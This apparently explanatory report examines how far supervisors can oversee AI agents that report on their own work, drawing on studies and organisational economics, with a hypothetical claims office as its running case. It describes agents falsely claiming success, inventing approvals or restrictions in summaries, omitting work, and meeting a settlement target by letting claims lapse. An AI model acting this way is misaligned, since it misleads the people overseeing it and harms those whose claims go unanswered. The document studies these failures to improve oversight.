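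Some reports are read only by another copy of the agent. An agent on a long job eventually runs out of room for its history, so the software has it write a summary, discards most of the history and starts a fresh copy that continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. The new copy treats the summary as its own notes, much as Kyle at HurumoAI treated the invented entries in its memory.

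*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested whether summaries of AI agents' work contain permissions or restrictions that the record contradicts. The tasks were artificial, and each came with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. In one set of runs with two small open models, AI readers confirmed that 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained invented restrictions, and that 0.1% and 1.3% contained false approvals.

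These rates are low partly because Chu looked for only one kind of error. They are also probably minimums, because the AI readers examined only summaries that a simple filter had flagged. Two people who read a sample of the same material found more errors than the AI readers did.

False approvals are rare but can do real damage. In one task, a man approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval, but the agent's summary mentioned only the approval. Chu restarted the successor agent from that point four times, and it renamed the folder twice. When Chu replaced the misleading sentence with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any of four runs. Across 30 summaries with false approvals, the same edit reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. However, Chu pooled these results after seeing them, and the improvement came from only one of the two models. Removing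 invented restrictions had a weaker effect, and it made no significant difference in the test Chu had planned in advance.

The instructions may have caused some of the invented restrictions. The original prompt stated that some actions needed approval but did not specify which ones. Chu replaced this with a sentence explaining that only the rules or the user's request could require approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with confirmed invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. Clearer instructions from a supervisor may therefore prevent some false reports.

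Chu also cites OpenAI's figures on summaries that two models wrote during training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's for containing instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without saying so. OpenAI reported that better grading reduced the rate in later training.

Errors in a summary can spread because the next agent acts on them. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of the runs, the agent took that action to carry out a specific entry in the summary. The analysis covers only failures, so it shows how closely agents follow their summaries but not how often the summaries are wrong.

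Even an honest agent leaves out information that it does not realize is important. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes rules that several agents must work out in succession. Each agent sees a few clues but does not know that they matter, so it omits them from its notes, and the next agent cannot combine them with its own. Similarly, the claims agents might notice that many policyholders stop replying after the third request for documents. They would have no reason to mention this to the director if nothing in their goal made it seem important.

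Agents that get stuck can leave out work they have already done when they ask for help. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examines help requests that coding agents wrote when they met an obstacle they could not remove. It rates 74.1% of the requests as sufficient for a person to take over and 25.9% as only partly sufficient. The agents reliably explained what had broken but often failed to mention what they had already fixed or checked. These omissions leave the supervisor with an incomplete account, even though they do not flatter the agent.

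### Evidence from other kinds of work

The closest evidence to the claims office comes from customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 conversations between agents from eight model families and simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. After each conversation, a program checked whether the company's database was in the right state. Advani looked for *false success*, where the agent told the customer it had done something, such as issuing a refund, but the check showed the task had failed.

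Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks, 47% of failed retail tasks and 3% of failed telecoms tasks. Because most tasks succeeded, these false claims occurred in about 10% of all airline and retail conversations and 0.4% of telecoms ones. The share of failures that agents falsely claimed as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani classified the final messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully", and the labels matched a manual check of 200 messages in 91.5% of cases.

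The telecoms result may be the most useful for a supervisor. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the company's records, but in the telecoms tasks the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but cautions that telecoms was the only such setting, that it had only 15 false successes, and that it may differ from the others in other ways.

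Advani also asked five AI models to judge whether the agents had succeeded. The models did little better than chance at separating true successes from false ones, apparently because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. The model in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study was also too generous. Error rates that depend on an AI judge may therefore be too low, unless the researchers gave the judge independent facts, as Smyth and colleagues did with their lists of untouched files.

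There is much less evidence from outside coding and customer service. Two of the five OverclaimBench tasks involved documents instead of code. These two had the largest collections, and agents read the smallest share of the material in them. According to *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), clinicians who review AI-drafted notes for patient handovers still find omissions and mischaracterisations. But those notes describe the work of doctors and nurses, so they do not show how an AI system reports on its own work.

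A director of a real claims office would have to extrapolate from these studies. If reports are less slanted when people can check the work directly, claims agents may misreport their work more often than coding agents do. Nobody can confirm that without comparing the agents' reports with independent evidence, such as bank payment records.

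## What people catch when they review an agent's account

An error in a report does less harm if the reader notices it. The best evidence on how often readers notice errors comes from small studies, where participants missed many of them despite having far more information than the claims director has.

### The missing item in the basket

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. As the agent works, it produces a *trace* containing its plan, a text description of each step and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

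In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch the browser or take it over. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

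These figures count the attempts in which the person and the agent together failed, so they do not measure how often people overlooked an error. In six of the aquarium attempts, for example, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but they did not reach the right answer either.

The one wrong pizza order is a clearer case of a missed error. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent wrote that three items had gone into the basket, and the participant read this and believed it, but the basket in the browser held two. The researchers call the agent's text a log, but it described what the agent had supposedly done rather than recording what was in the basket.

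Many participants checked the agent's trace only when the final answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". Reviewers who check only odd answers will catch a saving of $9,000 on aquarium tickets, but they would miss an error that looks plausible, such as a settlement rate of 92%.

### Why a sensible process reassures

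The trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of summarising it. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each summary to judge finished tasks.

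When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 9 of 23 judgments (39%) with the flowchart, 12 of 23 (52%) with the citations and 15 of 23 (65%) with the specification. Each summary came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from harder tasks. Participants spent nearly nine minutes a task with the specification and about six and a half with the others.

Several participants who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same.

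A list of the agent's steps can reveal that one is missing. One participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. But a list seldom shows that the agent carried out a step badly. "Find the child's ticket price" looks sensible whether the agent found the price or guessed it, so a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right. The claims agents' process would also look sensible for the 1,500 people who gave up.

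In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who overlooked an error in a model's reasoning trusted the model about as much as when the reasoning was sound.

### A faster display and what twelve people can show

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace, so clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four results with the old display and four with the new one. Half the results were wrong.

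The researchers report *effect sizes*, which express a difference relative to how much the measurements vary. Participants who found an error took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. Times typically varied by about 62 seconds around those averages, so the difference is 41/62, or about 0.67 of the usual spread. A correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65, and the sign is negative because the time fell. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The interval in the last column gives a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

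| Measure | Old display | New display | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Judgments that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display, and that the improvement came entirely from no longer rejecting correct results, which they had done twice with the old one.

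The study does not rule out an effect of the new display on accuracy. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.18 would take a couple of hundred people. The interval for speed includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats judgments by the same person as if they came from different people. The rise in misplaced confidence is worrying enough to justify a larger study.

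The researchers suspect, plausibly, that the green ticks in the new display made people more confident. They had added a tick by hand beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. If so, the display made the agent's claims look like the results of an inspection.

### Explanations persuade whether or not they are right

Researchers once hoped that people would spot an AI system's mistakes more easily if the system explained itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was much more accurate than the people in the earlier experiments supporting this idea. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have improved their scores.

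One study recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering law-school admission questions. Working with the AI helped, but adding explanations did not help significantly more than showing how confident the AI was. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The book reviews were an exception. Explanations there improved people's performance when the AI erred, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for people to see.

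Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found a similar pattern with modern language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer.

| What came with the answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
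|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement whether the AI was right or wrong. Sources raised it when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as a useful check should. People also agreed less with a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% for consistent explanations). In one such explanation, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half.

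Explanations also made people less curious. When the AI gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, and 28% if it had one. This supports Nguyen's suggestion that people stop inquiring when a matter seems clear.

Sources helped, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a source behind a wrong answer, they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they did not. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the sources may explain only part of the difference.

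The case for relying on a well-informed agent looks better if the AI is usually right. Suppose people behaved as in the table but the AI were right 90% of the time. They would then be right about 72% of the time with explanations and 63% with bare answers. Explanations would help because most of the extra agreement would be with correct answers. Accepting every answer would do better than either, at 90%, though the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which makes independent judgment look worse than usual. But a supervisor reviews reports to find the 10% of answers that are wrong, and explanations did not help people find wrong answers.

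### Readers who cannot check

Most of these participants could look something up. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people closer to the position of a supervisor who cannot. They gave secondary-school graduates problems from a notoriously hard Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants could follow but mostly not solve. An AI had answered half of the problems correctly. Each group of 25 participants saw something different alongside the AI's answers. The last column is calculated from the overall accuracy figures they published.

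| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and arguments in its favour | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The model's reasoning helped people recognise right answers, so it did more than persuade them, but it did not help them recognise wrong ones. Only the arguments on both sides seem to have helped with wrong answers, and that six-point difference could be chance, since each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even with the best of these aids, people who could not check the answers accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

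### Shortcuts at work

Professional reviewers have more at stake than people in experiments, but they also have less time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers seldom watched an agent work. They reviewed the result afterwards and took shortcuts when they did.

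Several people treated the plan they had agreed with the agent as a description of what it had done. One said, "I don't care what it does in between". Since agents' reports tend to revert to describing the plan, a report can match the plan even when both are wrong about what the agent did.

Many developers read test results instead of code. That can be a good check if a person has confirmed that the tests cover what matters and actually ran. It was also common to skim the agent's summary and reasoning for anything strange. One developer who did this felt able to see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said", which means judging the agent's work by its own account.

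The developers also deferred to agents on subjects they did not know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two different agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, although both agents may well make some of the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since reviewing everything would use up much of the time the agent saves. Developers found unfamiliar code slow to read and felt they had to review all of it again each time an agent fixed something. Some did read everything, including one who had to know exactly how the code worked because colleagues relied on that knowledge. We cannot tell from the interviews how many errors each shortcut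 lets through. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

The full record is often too long to be much help. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

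In one case from fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and comparing it with the correct figure would not have exposed the error. The scientists discovered the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The same method could easily fail on the next group of flies.

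The laboratory also had a quick check that worked well. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so a plot of their positions should show two lines rising and falling in turn. If it doesn't, an early step in the analysis has gone wrong. A biologist can see this without reading the agent's account. But the plot can look fine when other things are wrong. Indexing starts at zero in Python and at one in MATLAB, and an agent that overlooks this when moving data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

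### Whether better displays and training would be enough

It is reasonable to expect these tools to improve, since they are new and bad. Links to sources have already made people less likely to agree with wrong answers, and the specification may have helped people find errors. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study had less than an hour with a display that many found hard to learn, so they might do better with practice.

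In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) present a promising design for agents that search the web. They found that only a quarter of an agent's steps in 96 recorded tasks mattered for checking its answer. Their system picks out the pages that matter and reopens them as the agent left them, with the same search terms and filters. A user looking for a flat can then see that the agent searched the wrong area, and correct the search there. Among tasks that the 14 participants completed correctly, the system significantly reduced their time and effort. It picked out about 86% of the pages that human readers had marked as evidence and missed the rest.

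Training and working conditions might help too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. It recommends interfaces that make people stop and think at important moments, training in recognising fatigue, rotating reviewers, and practice that maintains their knowledge of the work. The proposals come from research on automation, and nobody has yet shown how much they would improve the supervision of agents.

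The successful designs mostly make it easier to reach evidence that already exists. Zhang and colleagues' users could open the web pages, and the links that Kim and colleagues provided led to real sources. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants had unrestricted use of a browser, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have hidden differences between the two displays. If the claims director clicked on the 92% and got well-organised case notes written by the agents, the display would be better, but the evidence would still come from the agents.

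None of these studies gave two groups of supervisors the same reports and let only one group open the files, so they don't show how much of what reviewers catch depends on the files rather than on careful reading. Participants also knew they were supposed to judge whether the results were right, and in the experiments with a fixed mix of answers, between a sixth and two thirds of the answers were wrong. A director who has read eleven satisfactory monthly reports has less reason to be alert when the twelfth arrives. Passi and Singh warn that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent.

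## Who decides when the agent describes the options

A director who misses errors in the agents' reports still has the right to overrule the agents. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right *formal authority* and distinguish it from *real authority*, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over it. The top executives may in turn control the board, but they often approve the divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

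In Aghion and Tirole's model, a supervisor and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would turn out very badly, so a supervisor who has learned nothing will not pick one at random. A subordinate who has investigated recommends his own favourite. An informed supervisor can ignore the recommendation and choose the project she likes best, but an uninformed one does better to accept it, provided the subordinate's favourites are on average better for her than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the supervisor could have refused.

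### The price of not knowing

Leaving out the cost of investigating, the supervisor's expected benefit is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Here E is the probability that the supervisor is informed, e is the probability that the agent is informed, B is the value of the supervisor's best option, and α is the share of B that the supervisor gets from the agent's preferred option.

Suppose the claims director wants to shorten waiting times, and the best option is worth 100 to the director. The agents are informed 90% of the time, and their preferred option is worth 80 to the director. A director who is informed half the time can expect 50 + 36 = 86, and the agents make 45% of the decisions. A director who is never informed can expect 72, and the agents make 90% of the decisions, with nobody knowing enough to act in the other 10%.

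The dependent director gives up control of nearly everything but loses only 14 points, which may be worth the time saved. The exchange is much worse if α is really 0.3. Perhaps the best option was to rewrite a confusing form, but the agents prefer a shorter deadline for documents, which gets files closed on time mainly because more people give up.

| | α = 0.8 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Director informed half the time | 86 | 63.5 |
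| Director never informed | 72 | 27 |

The agents describe the shorter deadline as a success worth 80, so a director who estimates α from their reports will still expect 72 while getting 27.

The same mistake makes this director undervalue checking. They think being informed half the time is worth 14 points, but it is worth 36.5. If they had to give up 20 points for it, they would decline and end up worse off. Similarly, the supervisor in Aghion and Tirole's model investigates less the more closely she thinks the subordinate's preferences match her own.

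In Aghion and Tirole's model, a supervisor who loses control gets some benefit in return, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect to be overruled less often. They even conclude that a firm may do well to overload its managers, because an overloaded manager cannot interfere much. It is doubtful that a director would get the same benefit from AI agents. The agents would probably read the claims just as thoroughly if they expected to be overruled, though they would finish sooner without the interruptions.

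Overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority, and a supervisor of many fast agents is likely to face both. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes users who act as "approvers", whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. The paper lists how to prevent meaningless approvals as an open question.

Counting approvals would not show how meaningful they are. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often supervisors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. A director who has approved 200 out of 200 proposals might have agents that know exactly what the director wants, or might be approving whatever they propose.

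### The monarch and the officials

The German sociologist Max Weber described this problem in government early in the twentieth century. In *Bureaucracy*, part of his *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968), he compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. He thought the comparison applied whether the master was a parliament, a president, a monarch or the people.

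Weber also thought an absolute monarch was in some ways weaker than a constitutional king. The absolute monarch had more formal authority but got information only from his officials, while public criticism helped the constitutional king control his officials. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

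AI agents would probably have carried out Frederick's decrees, and they need not share the motive that Weber saw in officials, who kept secrets to protect their power and preferred a poorly informed parliament. But the agents' obedience does not give the director real authority if they also supplied the reasons for the order. If they report that slow policyholders are the main cause of delay, and the director then orders a shorter deadline, they will be obeying a decision they largely made.

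Weber argued that being indispensable does not by itself make officials powerful, since slave owners could not do without slaves, yet the slaves did not rule. An insurer that relies on agents for all its claims work may therefore still control that work. Much depends on whether the insurer has other ways to learn about it. Rulers used councils in which one expert could keep another in check, and Weber wanted parliament to have full access to the information that made the executive powerful. According to *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*, German parliamentary committees can now take evidence with powers normally reserved for criminal investigations.

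### Choosing what goes on the list

A supervisor can compare options carefully and still have little control if somebody else chose the options. If the agents offer the director only a shorter deadline, worth 30, or no change, the director will sensibly pick the shorter deadline. The agents left out rewriting the form, which is worth 100. Political scientists call the power to choose the options *agenda control*.

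Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. These officials can get a larger budget when rejection would leave voters worse off. Suppose the typical voter in a school district wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. This voter will accept up to $20 million if rejection would leave the schools with nothing, but only up to $12 million if it would leave them with $8 million.

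Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often fell back to little or nothing. From 1987 to 1990, it fell back to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

The law set the fallback in both cases, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know what it is. But a director in sole-source dependence learns from the agents what will happen if the director refuses. In the school example, if the fallback is $8 million but voters believe it is $4 million, they will accept up to $16 million. That is $6 million more than they want, whereas refusing would have left them only $2 million short.

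The members of a supervising board can also disagree, which is a further weakness. Suppose three department heads are to share $90,000 of savings, but a chair who controls the agenda wants the money for another project. The chair can propose a series of changes that each benefit two of the three heads (amounts in thousands of dollars).

| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Chair's project | In favour |
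|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First vote | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 | A and B |
| Second vote | 45 | 0 | 10 | 35 | A and C |
| Third vote | 0 | 5 | 15 | 70 | B and C |
| Fourth vote | 1 | 6 | 0 | 83 | A and B |

These department heads are short-sighted, but looking ahead might not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly broad conditions, an agenda setter who can keep making proposals gets her favourite outcome even from voters who look ahead, whatever the starting point. A lone director who understood the options would be safer, because each change would have to be an improvement for the same person.

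The agent's developer may also have narrowed the list. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave language models 20 business decisions with two options each, and varied the context to see whether their recommendations would change. One model was available both before and after its developer trained it to follow values such as safety and honesty, and the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate reasons to do so. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so, but Park could not test them before training, so they are weaker evidence about the cause. The training also changed whose interests the model's recommendations put first. Some of this rigidity is meant to prevent harm, but a director cannot remove the rest by writing better instructions.

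A short list can also be useful. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that limits which actions a person may take at each step. One setting controls how many actions remain, from all of them down to one. People made better decisions with its help, but unlike the claims director, who sees only the list, they could observe the situation for themselves, sometimes more fully than the system could.

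### The case for handing over

If the agents effectively decide anyway, the director might do better to let them decide openly. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) shows that a supervisor should delegate a decision to a better-informed agent rather than ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is small relative to the supervisor's uncertainty.

For example, the director has to set aside money for a batch of storm claims, and any amount from zero to $100,000 is equally likely to be right. The agents know the right amount but always want $10,000 more. If they decide, the reserve will be $10,000 too high.

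If the director decides on the agents' advice, subtracting $10,000 from each recommendation will not work, because agents that expected this would add $20,000. With these numbers, the most the agents can credibly convey is whether the right amount is above or below $30,000. The director then budgets the middle of the range they indicate, which is $65,000 if the amount is above and $15,000 if it is below. The agents have no reason to mislead. When the right amount is exactly $30,000, they want $40,000, which is halfway between the two budgets, so they prefer the larger budget only when the right amount is above $30,000. The director is no longer biased towards spending too much, but is wrong by $14,500 on average, which is worse than the $10,000 overspend from handing over the decision.

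In this example, the director does better by letting the agents decide whenever they want less than $25,000 extra. Above that, their advice is worthless, so the director should ignore it and set aside $50,000, which will be off by $25,000 on average.

This is a strong argument for delegating much work to AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most current agents have no hidden agenda, though they may still behave in undesirable ways. If an agent is only slightly biased and the supervisor knows little, second-guessing the agent will often lead to worse decisions.

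The argument is weaker for an agent with a fixed bias left over from training. If the agents added $10,000 regardless of what the director did with their advice, the director could subtract it and get exactly the right answer. Keeping the decision would then be better than handing it over, but only if the director knew the size of the bias.

### Knowing how close the interests are

Handing over the decision also requires knowing roughly how biased the agents are. If the director believes the agents want $10,000 extra but they want $40,000, every reserve will be $40,000 too high, whereas ignoring them would have cost $25,000 on average. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, note an earlier result of Ottaviani's that asking for advice beats handing over the decision in this kind of model when the supervisor is unsure of the agent's bias.

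An AI agent's bias in describing the options may also change over time. Baum and colleagues argue that economists' usual assumption of rival interests does not carry over to AI agents, and they replace it with misalignment and drift in the agent's behaviour. A test the developer runs in March may therefore be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour in September, especially if the developer has updated the model.

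*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence about the system accumulates, instead of fixing that authority in advance. That seems sensible if the evidence comes from outcomes the supervisor can observe, but if it comes from the agent's own reports, an agent that overstates its success will gain more authority.

Many of a supervisor's decisions are also yes-or-no responses to the agent's proposals, which are simpler than choosing an amount. Garfagnini and colleagues find that the advantage Dessein found for delegation disappears in these cases. If the agent's bias is small, a supervisor with no information of their own gets the same result by following advice as by delegating. If the bias is so large that the advice is worthless, delegating is worse. A supervisor who has some evidence does strictly better by keeping the decision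 and listening to the agent, because they can follow the agent when their evidence is inconclusive and overrule it when their evidence is strong.

### Taking a decision back

A supervisor might let the agent act but keep a veto. Dessein finds that this usually leaves the supervisor worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007) disagrees, and in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* presents a model in which a veto can be better even when the agent's bias is small, because it discourages the agent from proposing poor projects.

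The value of a veto depends partly on what happens after the supervisor uses it. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) shows that a supervisor who can choose the fallback can use a veto to achieve any result that the agent's incentives allow. For example, the director could decide in advance that if they reject an agent's proposal to refuse a claim, a human handler will take over that claim. They would then know what would follow a rejection without asking the agents.

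Aghion and Tirole also describe *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the supervisor can reverse the decision later at a cost. This suits AI agents well because they can work quickly while the supervisor saves attention for serious mistakes. Suppose replacing the shorter deadline with the rewritten form would cost 40. The director would gain 100 − 30 = 70, so the change would be worth making.

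But if the director relies on the agents' reports, the deadline seems to be worth 80. Even a director who has thought of rewriting the form and knows that doing so is worth 100 will see a gain of only 20 and leave the deadline in place. The director still has the authority to reverse the decision, but would need a reason that the agents did not give, such as a letter from a policyholder who gave up.

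## Setting and revising goals on the agent's account

Supervisors set the agents' goals as well as deciding which of their proposals to accept. They also have to revise those goals, changing a target, a priority or a constraint as they learn more. The claims director's first goal was to settle 90% of claims within five days. To decide whether to keep, tighten or drop it, the director needs five kinds of information that only the agents can provide.

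| What the director needs to know | What the agents report | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| How things stand | 92% settled within five days | 77% settled, 15% withdrawn, 8% still open |
| What is feasible | The office beat its target | The office beats its target only by closing claims that nobody settled |
| What it costs | No extra staff or spending | 1,500 people gave up |
| Who is affected | 10,000 policyholders, as a total | Mainly people who found it hard to keep sending documents |
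| Whether reaching the target served its purpose | Nothing, since nobody asked | Some people got their money quickly and others never got an answer |

The report makes 90% look too easy, so the director raises the target to 95%. The agents now have to close 300 of the 800 files that used to stay open past the fifth day. These are probably the complicated ones, and the easiest way to close a complicated claim is to keep asking for documents. If 300 more people give up, withdrawals rise to 1,800 and the reported figure rises to 95%, while the true figure stays at 77%. The director reads that the tougher target worked, but those 300 people get no decision, when under the old target they would have had one a few days late.

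### Waiting times for veterans

Something similar happened at the Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US armed forces. In 1995 it set a goal of scheduling appointments within 30 days, and by 2010 its figures showed that it did so for nearly all of them. According to *VA Health Care* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, the service cut the goal to 14 days in fiscal year 2011 because these figures had improved. A year later it added a goal of seven days for primary care.

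GAO found the figures unreliable. Schedulers entered a "desired date", the day the patient or doctor wanted the appointment, and the service counted the wait from that date. If a veteran asked for 1 March and the first free appointment was on 10 April, the wait was 40 days. But a scheduler who entered 10 April as the desired date would record no wait. The auditors met three schedulers who changed the desired date to suit the available appointments. The department's inspector general had already called the waiting times unreliable in 2007.

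The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the service, concluded in a 2014 internal audit that the 14-day target for new appointments was "simply not attainable" with the doctors' time available, and that its leaders had imposed the target before finding out what resources it would take. Associated Press' *VA audit* (2014) adds that some schedulers were pressured to make waits look shorter, and that 13% of the scheduling staff interviewed said they had received instructions about the dates they entered. Debra Draper, who directed GAO's work on health care, said in the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the original mistake was to shorten the target based on data that had been unreliable for years, which showed officials meeting the old target for more than 95% of veterans.

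The misreporting began before the target was tightened, though the evidence of pressure on schedulers suggests that the harder target made it worse. The officials also had far more information than the claims director has. Patients complained, journalists wrote about long waits, and the service surveyed its patients' satisfaction. The officials tightened the goal anyway, but the complaints and press reports helped to prompt the audit that exposed the misreporting.

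### Why this is more than bad luck

Perhaps the claims director and the veterans' service just happened to have bad figures. But there is an argument that a supervisor in sole-source dependence should expect this kind of trouble:

1. To revise a goal well, a supervisor needs evidence that could show the present goal to be mistaken.
2. In sole-source dependence, that evidence can reach the supervisor only through the agent.
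3. The present goal shapes the agent's account.
4. Evidence against the present goal is therefore what the supervisor is most likely to miss.

A review of a goal seems to need evidence, since a review that could only end in approval would be a waste of time. This assumes that evidence can count against a goal, which many people would deny. They would argue that goals express what somebody wants and that facts show only how to get it. On this view, the director can decide what the claims office is for without consulting anybody's figures.

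The objection is partly right. No settlement rate could prove that the insurer ought to treat people decently. But treating people decently is a *final end*, something the director wants for its own sake. "Settle 90% within five days" is an *intermediate target*, which the director adopted because fast settlements seemed a good way to treat people decently. Whether they are a good way depends on the facts, including how the agents achieve them.

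Most of the goals that supervisors give agents are intermediate targets, for a reason that the economist Herbert Simon explained in his 1978 Nobel lecture. Organisations often cannot connect their broad goals to particular actions, so they judge decisions by narrower goals whose achievement they can observe. Simon had seen this in Milwaukee, where two city administrators had incompatible ideas of what a playground was. The public works administrator saw a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw a place where children could play with adult help. The broader goal did not determine which narrower one to use. Simon thought the choice would depend on the decision-maker's knowledge, experience and surroundings, and sometimes on self-interest.

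The philosopher John Dewey argued that facts bear on final ends too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. She decides that she does not want to go to the lake after all. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what it would take to reach it and what would follow.

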